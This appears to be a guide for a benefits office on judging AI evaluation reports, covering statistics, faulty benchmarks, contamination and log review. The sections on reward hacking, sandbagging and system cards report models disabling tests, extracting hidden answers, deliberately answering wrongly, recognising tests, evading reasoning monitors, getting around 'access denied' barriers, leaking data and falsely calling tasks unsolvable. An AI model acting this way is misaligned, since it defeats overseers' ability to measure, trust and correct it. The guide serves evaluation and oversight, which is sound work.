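Suppose an evaluator checks 100 letters for invented appeal deadlines and finds none. A model that invents a deadline in 3% of letters would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), assuming the letters are independent. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, an office that sends 10,000 letters a year would send about 300 with invented deadlines.

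Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit, so 300 trials without a failure would lower it to 1%. For 100 trials, the Wilson formula gives 3.7% rather than 3% because it allows for error at both ends of the interval, while the shortcut allows for it at only one.

The trials have to be independent. If the evaluator had the model draft five letters for each of 20 claims, the office shouldn't count them as 100 trials, because a model that handles a claim correctly once is likely to do so again.

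### Different tasks and repeated runs

Scores vary for two reasons. Another set of tasks might be easier or harder, and the model might answer the same task differently next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. When the model has one attempt at each task, the interval of 83% to 91% reflects both kinds of noise, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

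Running the same tasks more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs. To reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, an evaluator needs more tasks. At one extreme, the model always fails the same 30 tasks. Every rerun will then give 220, but the interval will still be 83% to 91%, because all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. At the other extreme, the model has an 88% chance of success on every task. Reruns will then mostly fall between 210 and 230, and averaging many of them will give a very precise estimate.

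An evaluator can make a score look too certain by treating five attempts at each of 250 tasks as 1,250 separate tasks. The interval would shrink to between 86% and 90%, which is far too narrow if the model keeps failing the same tasks. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Lowering the temperature, which makes answers less random, doesn't solve the problem either. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that at a temperature of 0.8 most of the variation came from repeated runs, while at 0.2 most came from the choice of tasks. The total was about the same at both temperatures. The evaluator in the office's case used a temperature of zero, so it would probably get nearly the same score if it ran the 250 tasks again, but that shouldn't reassure the office much about how the model will perform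 on its own files.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and on similar tasks

An interval also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions.

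Occasionally only benchmark accuracy matters, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. The benefits office needs generalized accuracy because none of its claim files are among the 250 tasks. The Wilson interval is suitable for this, provided the tasks are a fair sample of the kind the office cares about.

NIST compared ways of calculating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). The methods gave similar scores but different intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they included uncertainty from the choice of questions. As a result, some pairs of models differed clearly on the benchmark, but there wasn't enough evidence that they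 would differ on similar questions.

NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. With this method, an analyst uses every AI model's answers to every question to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which lets the analyst estimate performance on questions outside the test. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions, so an evaluator that uses it should state those assumptions and explain how it checked them.

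These models can also show differences that an average hides. In NIST's analysis, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, their answers to a repeated question were more consistent than on the logic problems, and their performance varied more between questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. So if an evaluator describes its 250 tasks as "hard", the office may learn little about how hard they were for the model.

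### How the scoring rule changes the score

When a model has several attempts at each task, the score depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the results. The table shows possible scores for a model that succeeds on 88% of single attempts. In the middle column, every attempt has an 88% chance of success, regardless of how the other attempts went. In the last column, the model always fails the same tasks.

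| What counts as success | Attempts independent | Same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 88% | 88% |
| At least two of three succeed | 96% | 88% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 99.8% | 88% |
| All five succeed | 53% | 88% |

The chance of three failures in a row is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.2%, which leaves 99.8% for at least one success. The 53% for five successes in a row comes from the same calculation as for a letter that depends on five facts. Real models' scores usually fall between the two columns, so readers need the results for each attempt to work out one kind of score from another.

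A vendor could honestly advertise any of these figures. The "at least one of three" figure is useful only if something can reliably pick out the right answer. At the benefits office, a caseworker would have to do that by checking all three drafts against the file. The "all five" figure is closer to what the office needs if it expects the same correct decision every time it runs the same file.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. The office needs the average to estimate how many drafts its staff will have to correct, and the worst-case figures to judge whether to send a letter unchecked.

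### Why related tasks make an interval too narrow

The usual formulas assume that tasks are independent, but tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one document. If the document is hard to read, the model may get every question wrong, and five failures then provide little more information than one.

Miller measured the effect on results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. On a mathematics test with the same 250 problems in ten languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%, so the number of questions per document isn't enough to predict the effect.

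Suppose the evaluator asked the benefits office's model five questions about each of 50 documents. In the worst case, the model gets all five right or all five wrong for each document. The evaluator then has only 50 independent results, of which 44 are successes, and the interval widens from 83–91% to 76–94%. The correct width is probably between these two, and calculating it requires the results for each document.

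Technical staff can use Miller's formula for grouped tasks if there are many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even that formula gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. They recommend a Bayesian method instead and publish code for it.

### Comparing two models

ISED gives the example of two models that get 83 and 87 questions right out of 100. The second looks better, but their separate intervals, about 74% to 89% and 79% to 92%, overlap a lot. Overlap is only a rough guide, and it is better to calculate an interval for the difference:

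difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

This gives a difference of 4 ± 10 points, or about −6 to +14. Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't show which model is better. Scores of 220 and 235 out of 250 (88% and 94%) also have overlapping intervals, but the interval for their 6-point difference is about 1 to 11, so the second model is probably better.

This formula is right for models that answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, the evaluator should compare them in pairs, task by task. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Only tasks that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. If the second model alone succeeded on *b* tasks and the first alone on *c*, the interval is:

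(*b* − *c* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)) ÷ *n*

Suppose a rival gets 230 of the same 250 document tasks right. The unpaired formula gives an interval of about −1 to +9 points for its 4-point lead. If the rival alone succeeded on 14 tasks and the office's model alone on 4, the paired interval is about +1 to +7, which favours the rival. If those counts were 25 and 15, the models would disagree on many more tasks, and the paired interval would widen to about −1 to +9.

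Pairing the results task by task can't separate the model with 83 correct answers from the one with 87. The best case for the second model is that it got everything the first did plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four of those tasks would favour the same model one time in eight by chance.

Evaluators rarely publish results for every task, but Wang has a rule of thumb that works without them. In a large collection of results, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. A lead is therefore probably real if it exceeds 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. This is about 4 points at 88% on 250 tasks and 7 points at 85% on 100. The evidence comes only from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and the rule is too rough for close cases. Averaging several attempts at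 each task can reveal smaller differences. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing reduces the lead needed from 12 points to 8, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### When a report gives no interval

A manager at the office can do the first four calculations in the table in a spreadsheet, using only counts from the report. The others usually need more data and someone who can write a simple script.

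| Calculation | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Interval for one score | Correct answers and number of tasks |
| Limit after zero failures | Number of independent trials |
| Unpaired difference between two models | Both counts for each model |
| Wang's rule of thumb | One model's score and the number of tasks |
| Paired difference | Each model's result on every task |
| Interval for related tasks | The result on every task, and which tasks belong together |
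| Variation between runs | Results of several attempts at each task |

If the report contains only a percentage, the office should ask how many tasks there were, since 88% could mean 22 out of 25. It should also ask how many separate documents the tasks came from, and whether the evaluator can share a list showing which tasks the model got right, identified only by number so that the tasks needn't be revealed. Until the evaluator replies, the office can use 83% to 91% as the narrowest plausible interval.

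### Errors that no interval covers

These intervals allow for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for errors in the answer key or differences between the test tasks and the user's own. Testing 2,500 typed invoices instead of 250 would narrow the interval to between 87% and 89%, but the office would learn nothing more about how well the model handles handwritten claim forms.

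The evaluator's choices can also change a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that rewording the prompt, changing the temperature or using a different model as judge can reverse a ranking. Standard intervals leave this variation out, and adding tasks makes the problem worse because it shrinks the interval but not the error from the prompt or the judge. The office can ask whether the evaluator tried other wordings and, if so, what the highest and lowest scores were. If three reasonable sets of instructions gave 80%, 86% and 88%, the office should plan for that whole range, even though 80% is below the interval around the published score.

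## Checking for known errors in evaluations

The interval around the benefits office's 88% is of little use unless the 220 accepted answers were right, the 30 rejected ones were wrong, and the model got its answers by reading the documents. Evaluators have documented many tests that failed one of these conditions. OpenAI wants reports to explain how the evaluator looked for such errors and how confirmed cases affected the score. A manager can check for these explanations without technical help and ask the evaluator for any that are missing. Most kinds of error tend to push a score in a particular direction, so the office can often tell whether an unchecked score is more likely to be too high or too low.

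### Faulty tasks

A task is faulty if a model can complete it correctly and still fail, or can pass without completing it correctly. The answer key may be wrong, the instructions may be ambiguous, or a file the model needs may be missing. Scoring can also be unfair, as when a software test accepts only one of several correct solutions.

Such faults are common even in well-known benchmarks. Human reviewers had already screened the 500 bug-fixing problems in SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were faulty. Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026 and reported errors in 42% of all its problems.

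| Benchmark | Tasks checked | How the auditors chose them | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Models often failed them | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI's audit) | 731 | The whole public set | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | All | The whole benchmark | 42% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | The whole set | 50% |

The τ-bench figure comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often, which is unusual for a sound task. From these they wrote a rubric, had language models apply it to the logs, and checked each question by hand. In nine tasks, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight more had ambiguous instructions, and another eight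 had database or grading errors. On average across 13 agents, an agent got 20.8% of tasks right in all five of its runs on the full set, and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

Faulty tasks usually make a score too low, because correct answers are counted as failures. They can also make it too high, if a wrong answer key matches the model's wrong answer or a lenient test passes poor work. An audit of only the failed tasks misses these errors, so the office should ask whether the evaluator rechecked a random sample of both the 30 failures and the 220 successes, how many errors it found, and what the score was before and after correction.

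Without logs, the office can still check the task set's version number. The report lists version 1.0, so the evaluator has probably published no corrections since it wrote the tasks in the spring. Other benchmarks have often needed corrections, so it is more likely that nobody has looked for errors than that there were none. A caseworker can also answer a few sample tasks and compare their answers with the key.

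Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can show. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that reads every document perfectly will score only about 95%. An office that needs 99% accuracy can't confirm it with such a test, no matter how many tasks it includes.

### Contamination

Contamination makes a score too high, because the model can remember or look up an answer it couldn't have worked out. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that frontier models had seen some of its problems in training. Evaluators can check for contamination in several ways, but each can miss it.

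The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on an evaluation's tasks is to search the training data for their text. Normally only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording misses translations and close variants. An outside evaluator can instead test whether the model reproduces details of a task that were left out of the prompt, as OpenAI recommends. If the model supplies the missing half of a question, the question was almost certainly in its training data. If it can't, it may still have learned something from the question without memorising the words.

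ISED's comparison of published and hidden tasks is another method. The evaluator can show that the two sets are equally hard by giving both to people or to older models.

An evaluator can check whether a model looks up answers during a test by blocking the source and seeing whether the score falls. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers online. When the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Models may still find answers on other sites or inside the test environment. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents found information about later versions of the software in the project's change history.

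A reader without logs can check for possible contamination by comparing dates. If a benchmark and its answers were online well before the developer trained the model, contamination is a serious possibility, and the report should explain what the evaluator did about it. It is also suspicious if a model does much better on a famous public benchmark than on a newer, private one that covers the same skill.

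The office's report is fairly reassuring here, since the tasks are private and the model had no internet access. But the tasks could still have reached the developer's training data, because the evaluator sent its documents to the developer's own service through an ordinary customer account, and the developer may be allowed to keep such data and train on it. METR won't run its private tasks through an outside provider of an open model unless the provider can promise to retain nothing. The office can ask whether the evaluator had the same protection, and whether it had tested the developer's earlier models on these tasks.

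### Reward hacking

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, described searching the logs of past evaluations for reward hacking. They found that models had looked up walkthroughs online for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, some models had installed a newer version of the software, and others had disabled checks that their solutions would have failed. On CVE-Bench, where models must exploit a particular security hole, some had instead overloaded the server until it crashed.

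These shortcuts produced at least 0.3% of results on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, looking up newer code accounted for at least 0.1% and disabling checks for at least 0.2%. The figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. They cover only successful attempts, which are the ones that raise a score.

A shortcut counts as reward hacking even if no written rule forbids it. NIST explains that if a model doesn't do what the evaluator intended the task to require, its score measures something else. Reward hacking also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. It may become more common as models improve. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, which could be passed only by taking a shortcut. Some leading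 models took one in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

#### METR's time horizon

The effect on a published result can be much larger than a few per cent, as METR's time-horizon estimates show. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has skilled people do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, currently six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time:

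*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on 8-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, but it is easy to misread as the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

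The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR has found that models perform much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. Even if Naam is wrong, a time horizon is very weak evidence of how well a model handles benefit letters.

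#### How the treatment of reward hacking changes the result

METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR accounted for them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more reward hacking from it than from any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

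| Treatment of runs with reward hacking | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting these runs as failures could be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks properly without the shortcut. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which greatly widens the interval. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models take shortcuts.

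OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions, and the figures are unflattering to OpenAI.

An evaluator should publish how many runs it disqualified and why, along with the score with and without those runs. Readers can search the evaluator's report and the developer's system card for "cheating", the word that METR and CAISI use. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," according to the trade publication R&D World.

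The model in the office's report had no tools and gave one answer at a time, so it had few opportunities for reward hacking. It could still have used a simple shortcut, such as copying the last number on the page if that was always the right amount. A caseworker might notice such a pattern in a handful of samples.

### Refusals

Most scoring methods count a refusal as a failure, so refusals make the score understate the model's ability. The evaluation report should give the number of refusals, because users need different precautions for refusals than for errors such as misreading a payslip.

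Refusals are hard to count with a keyword search. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the British AI Security Institute, CAISI and other bodies, describes a test on Cybench in which a model did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the logs and found that the model had called certain steps too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" found only a few cases, since models also refuse in other words.

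The researchers then had a language model sort each log into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. On 400 samples, the language model chose the same category as a human reader 99% of the time. The review also showed that some models had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so the researchers added this behaviour to their definition of an indirect refusal.

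When the office asks about refusals among the 30 failures, it should also ask how the evaluator identified them. Searching for the phrase "I can't help" would be a weak method because it can miss partial refusals. These are the most worrying refusals for an office that sends letters, because the letter can look finished. For example, a model might draft a letter about a domestic violence case but leave out the evidence that made it cautious.

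### Errors by automated graders

Programs that compare answers with a key tend to give scores that are too low, because they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "1200" instead of "1,200.00". Kirgis and colleagues list two larger cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task sets METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on acceptable answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

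Language models used as graders make less predictable mistakes. Dubois and colleagues warn that these graders can favour longer answers and answers written by themselves or similar models. The graders also sometimes report content that isn't there, or start doing the task instead of grading it. If the grader comes from the same developer as the model it grades, readers have reason to suspect that the score is too high.

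To check a model's grading, people should grade a sample of the same answers without first seeing the model's verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers a joint test by several governments' institutes, in which the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. They had learned to do this from an earlier round.

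A claim such as "the grader agreed with people 88% of the time" doesn't show that the grader can catch errors. If 88 of 100 answers are right, a grader that accepts everything will reach 88% agreement and catch none of the errors. Two other figures are more useful: how many of the answers that people rejected were also rejected by the grader, and how many good answers it wrongly failed.

The office's evaluator used an answer key, so the main risk is that the scoring was too strict. The office can ask whether a person looked at the rejected answers before the evaluator counted them as wrong. If a later report covers whole letters, a language model will probably have graded them, and how closely its grades match people's will matter much more.

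### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Sandbagging makes a score too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a score, because a model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual.

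The evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples.

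Either finding could mislead on its own. The near-perfect scores suggest that GPT-5.5 doesn't hide its abilities even when it has a reason to. They are weaker evidence of what it would do in a situation it thought was real, since a model that recognises a sandbagging test could answer honestly because it is being tested. Someone who knew only the 52% figure might conclude that the model was deceiving its testers, but it answered correctly in those samples too.

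The model also answered correctly in the 48% of samples without clear signs that it knew it was being tested, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, according to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this, so the model may have been aware in some of those samples too.

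The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the newer model is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. METR said that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad tendencies were easy to see, and that it would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer of them, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

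Tests can also accidentally contain clues that reveal they are tests. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, contained the folder name "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

The model might take more care with an obvious test than with routine files. For the benefits office, this is a more realistic worry than sandbagging, since a model has little obvious reason to underperform deliberately on payslips. The office can ask whether the instructions mentioned a test, whether the documents looked like real ones, and whether the evaluator read the model's reasoning. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account may have had access to only a summary of that reasoning, in which case it can't say much about whether the model knew it was being tested.

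### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra saturates FrontierMath's hardest tier, with a score of 98%, and ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9%. The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the provider adapter, and Astra did much worse with ARC Prize's standard harness.

Two models with similar high scores on a saturated test may differ a lot on harder work, even if the scores are accurate. Their few remaining failures may also be due more to faulty tasks than to the models' limitations. A test can be saturated even at a score of 88%. If every leading model gets between 87% and 89% on the same 250 tasks, errors in the answer key may be keeping them all from scoring higher. The office can check this by asking what the other models scored and whether they failed the same tasks.

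Time horizons have a similar problem. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. An estimate of 40 or 70 hours therefore depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve and a few results, and a bug or a shortcut could affect any of those results.

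METR has since updated its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR staff scored evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, but this figure is third-hand. Anyone who sees a time horizon in a vendor's brochure should check which set of tasks it comes from, because the 16-hour warning applies to the older set.

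### What log review adds

Many of the errors above came to light only because somebody read the logs.

Dubois and colleagues divide log review into seven steps. The reviewer decides what the review is for, organises the logs, reads some of them, and narrows the question to something observable, such as "Did missing tools cause the failures?" The remaining steps are to build an automatic scanner, check it against human labels, and use the results. The guide warns against skipping the manual reading, and recommends several kinds of log that are likely to be informative:

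- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may be shortcuts;
- runs that ended close to a limit or ran into tool errors;
- hard tasks that the model solved while it failed easier ones;
- tasks with different results from one attempt to the next.

Automated scanners for evaluation logs are improving. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses them to look for tool failures, guessing and answer-formatting problems. But scanners also miss problems, so reviewers have to sample the logs that a scanner didn't flag as well as those it did.

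After finding a problem, reviewers need to compare how often it occurs in successful and failed runs. If models tried shortcuts mainly in runs that failed, the shortcuts did little to raise the score.

Reading logs can also reveal risks that don't affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, in which a simulated customer pushes the agent to break airline policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on succeeding in all five runs of a task, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

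One objection to log review is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle, but argue that nobody can predict every shortcut a capable agent will find. Another objection is that only results matter, so a clever shortcut is itself a sign of ability. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, and success through a shortcut that works only in the test doesn't predict that.

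The third objection is that the language models used to read logs are expensive and make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, and cheaper than running more tests. That is plausible for obvious behaviour, such as a flat refusal, but less certain for subtle behaviour, since Dubois and colleagues list among the open questions how well scanners work on long logs and how many human labels are needed to check a scanner.

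The logs for the benefits office's report are simpler to review than those from an agent test, because each contains only a document, a question and an answer. The evaluator could read all 30 failures in a day. Suppose it does so and also rechecks 40 of the 220 successes, chosen at random.

| What the evaluator finds | Number | What it means for the office |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the document | 16 of 30 failures | Wrong letters that look right |
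| The answer was correct, but the key or its format was wrong | 7 of 30 failures | No problem with the model |
| The model refused | 4 of 30 failures | Staff must write these letters themselves |
| The answer ran out of tokens | 3 of 30 failures | The office can raise the limit |
| A wrong answer matched an error in the key | 1 of 40 successes | More wrong letters that look right |

One error in 40 successes suggests about five or six in all 220, though a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The corrected total is about 221 or 222 right answers, or 89%, so the score hardly changes. But the office now knows that about 9% of the answers were wrong with nothing to warn a caseworker, while about 3% were refusals or unfinished answers that anyone would notice. It needs the 9% figure to decide how carefully staff should check the drafts.

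### The checks in order of effort

The office can work down this list and stop when the remaining doubts no longer affect its decision. The times are rough guesses for a report of this size.

| Effort | Check | Reason to doubt the score |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, reading only | Search the report and system card for "cheating", "reward hacking", "contamination", "refusal" and "awareness" | None of them appears, or the system card admits a problem that the report ignores |
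| Minutes, reading only | Compare the date the tasks went online with the model's training and test dates | The answers were public before training, or the model had internet access |
| Minutes, reading only | See how close the score is to the maximum, or a time horizon to the longest tasks | Leading models all have similar scores, or few tasks are as long as the horizon |
| One letter | Ask how many tasks the evaluator rechecked and how it chose them | It checked none, or only failures |
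| One letter | Ask for the failures by type: mistakes, refusals, unfinished answers and scoring errors | The evaluator has never looked |
| One letter | Ask how many runs it disqualified, and for the score with and without them | The scores differ widely and the report gives only one |
| One letter, if a language model did the grading | Ask how many of the answers that people rejected it also rejected | There was no human check, or the people saw its verdicts first |
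| A caseworker's morning | Answer ten sample tasks, compare the results with the key, and look for shortcuts | The caseworker disagrees with the key, or can guess answers without reading |
| A day or two, with logs | Read random failures and successes, plus the successes with the fewest steps | Right answers marked wrong, wrong answers marked right, or answers the model looked up |
| A week or more, with logs and technical staff | Build a scanner for one kind of error and test it against human labels | The error is common among successes |

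## Comparing the report with the model's known limits

The benefits office learned from the evaluator's log review how the model failed on 250 questions about single documents. To draft a letter, the model also has to combine documents, notice what is missing and leave other people's records alone, none of which the 250 questions tested. Other testers have probably looked at some of this, and a manager can read their findings without technical help to decide which weaknesses the office should test itself.

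Suppose the office's model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The 88% figure is still invented, but the results OpenAI and others have published for Astra are real.

### Ranking the sources

The developer's system card is the best place to start. The developer knows the model better than anyone and has no reason to invent faults in its own product. But it chose most of the tests, so the model may have weaknesses that the card doesn't mention.

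The second source to check is other evaluators' reports. The Evaluation Cards tool lists many of their results, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains how to see which of a model's results came from its developer and which came from others. The coalition warns readers not to take a missing result as evidence of safety. A short test that found no problems isn't strong evidence of safety either. According to NPR, SecureBio had four business days to test Astra before its release, although the AEF-1 standard describes at least 20 as often necessary.

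Corrections by benchmark maintainers rank third. They can change what an old score means, as the audits of faulty tasks did, but they don't reveal new weaknesses. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests whether agents can do software work by typing commands. In its first published results for version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost level, at 34.4% and 33.8%. The maintainers then removed eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Fable 5 at 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3% on the new version.

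Incident reports come fourth. They are good evidence that a model can fail in a certain way, but they seldom show how often it would fail that way in ordinary use.

Results for the previous version are the weakest evidence, because developers fix old faults. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in its benchmark of long office jobs on a computer. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released two months after Opus 4.8, at 44.3%. A weakness in the old version is worth testing for, but it isn't a reason to reject the new one.

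### Finding the limits in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 80 figures, most of them unrelated to benefit letters. The office can find the relevant parts in a few steps.

Downstream users should read the change log first. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month. One revision corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because OpenAI had misconfigured the original run. The launch announcement gives 63.4% on the professional version of that test, and the corrected card gives 64.7%. Corrections can also concern the test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first listed a limit of a million tokens for one test, but Anthropic later corrected this to an unlimited budget.

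The office can read the overview next, where developers tend to put improvements first. The fifth of OpenAI's seven points about Astra's safety is that its "monitorability" has decreased, meaning that its written reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. The office can then search the rest of the card, including the appendices, for words that often accompany an admission, such as "limitation", "regression", "still", "more frequent", "not representative" and "does not establish". For each weakness, it should write down what went wrong, how often, under what conditions, and whether its own use is similar.

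Several of the findings matter to an office that handles claim files:

- A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a line in an uploaded document telling it to approve the claim. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested Astra with 1,810 such attacks. On average, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
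- OpenAI gave the model tasks that called for a search, but made the search tool unavailable. It then counted how often the model failed to admit this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 10 times as often as Astra.
- In simulated workplaces, Astra sometimes met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. In 19% of runs it looked for a way around it.
- In another workplace test, 3.0% of tasks ended in an unwanted outcome even when Astra had instructions about when to ask for approval. The rate for leaking data was 4.5%.
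- When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them. A claimant's own view of the case might have the same effect.

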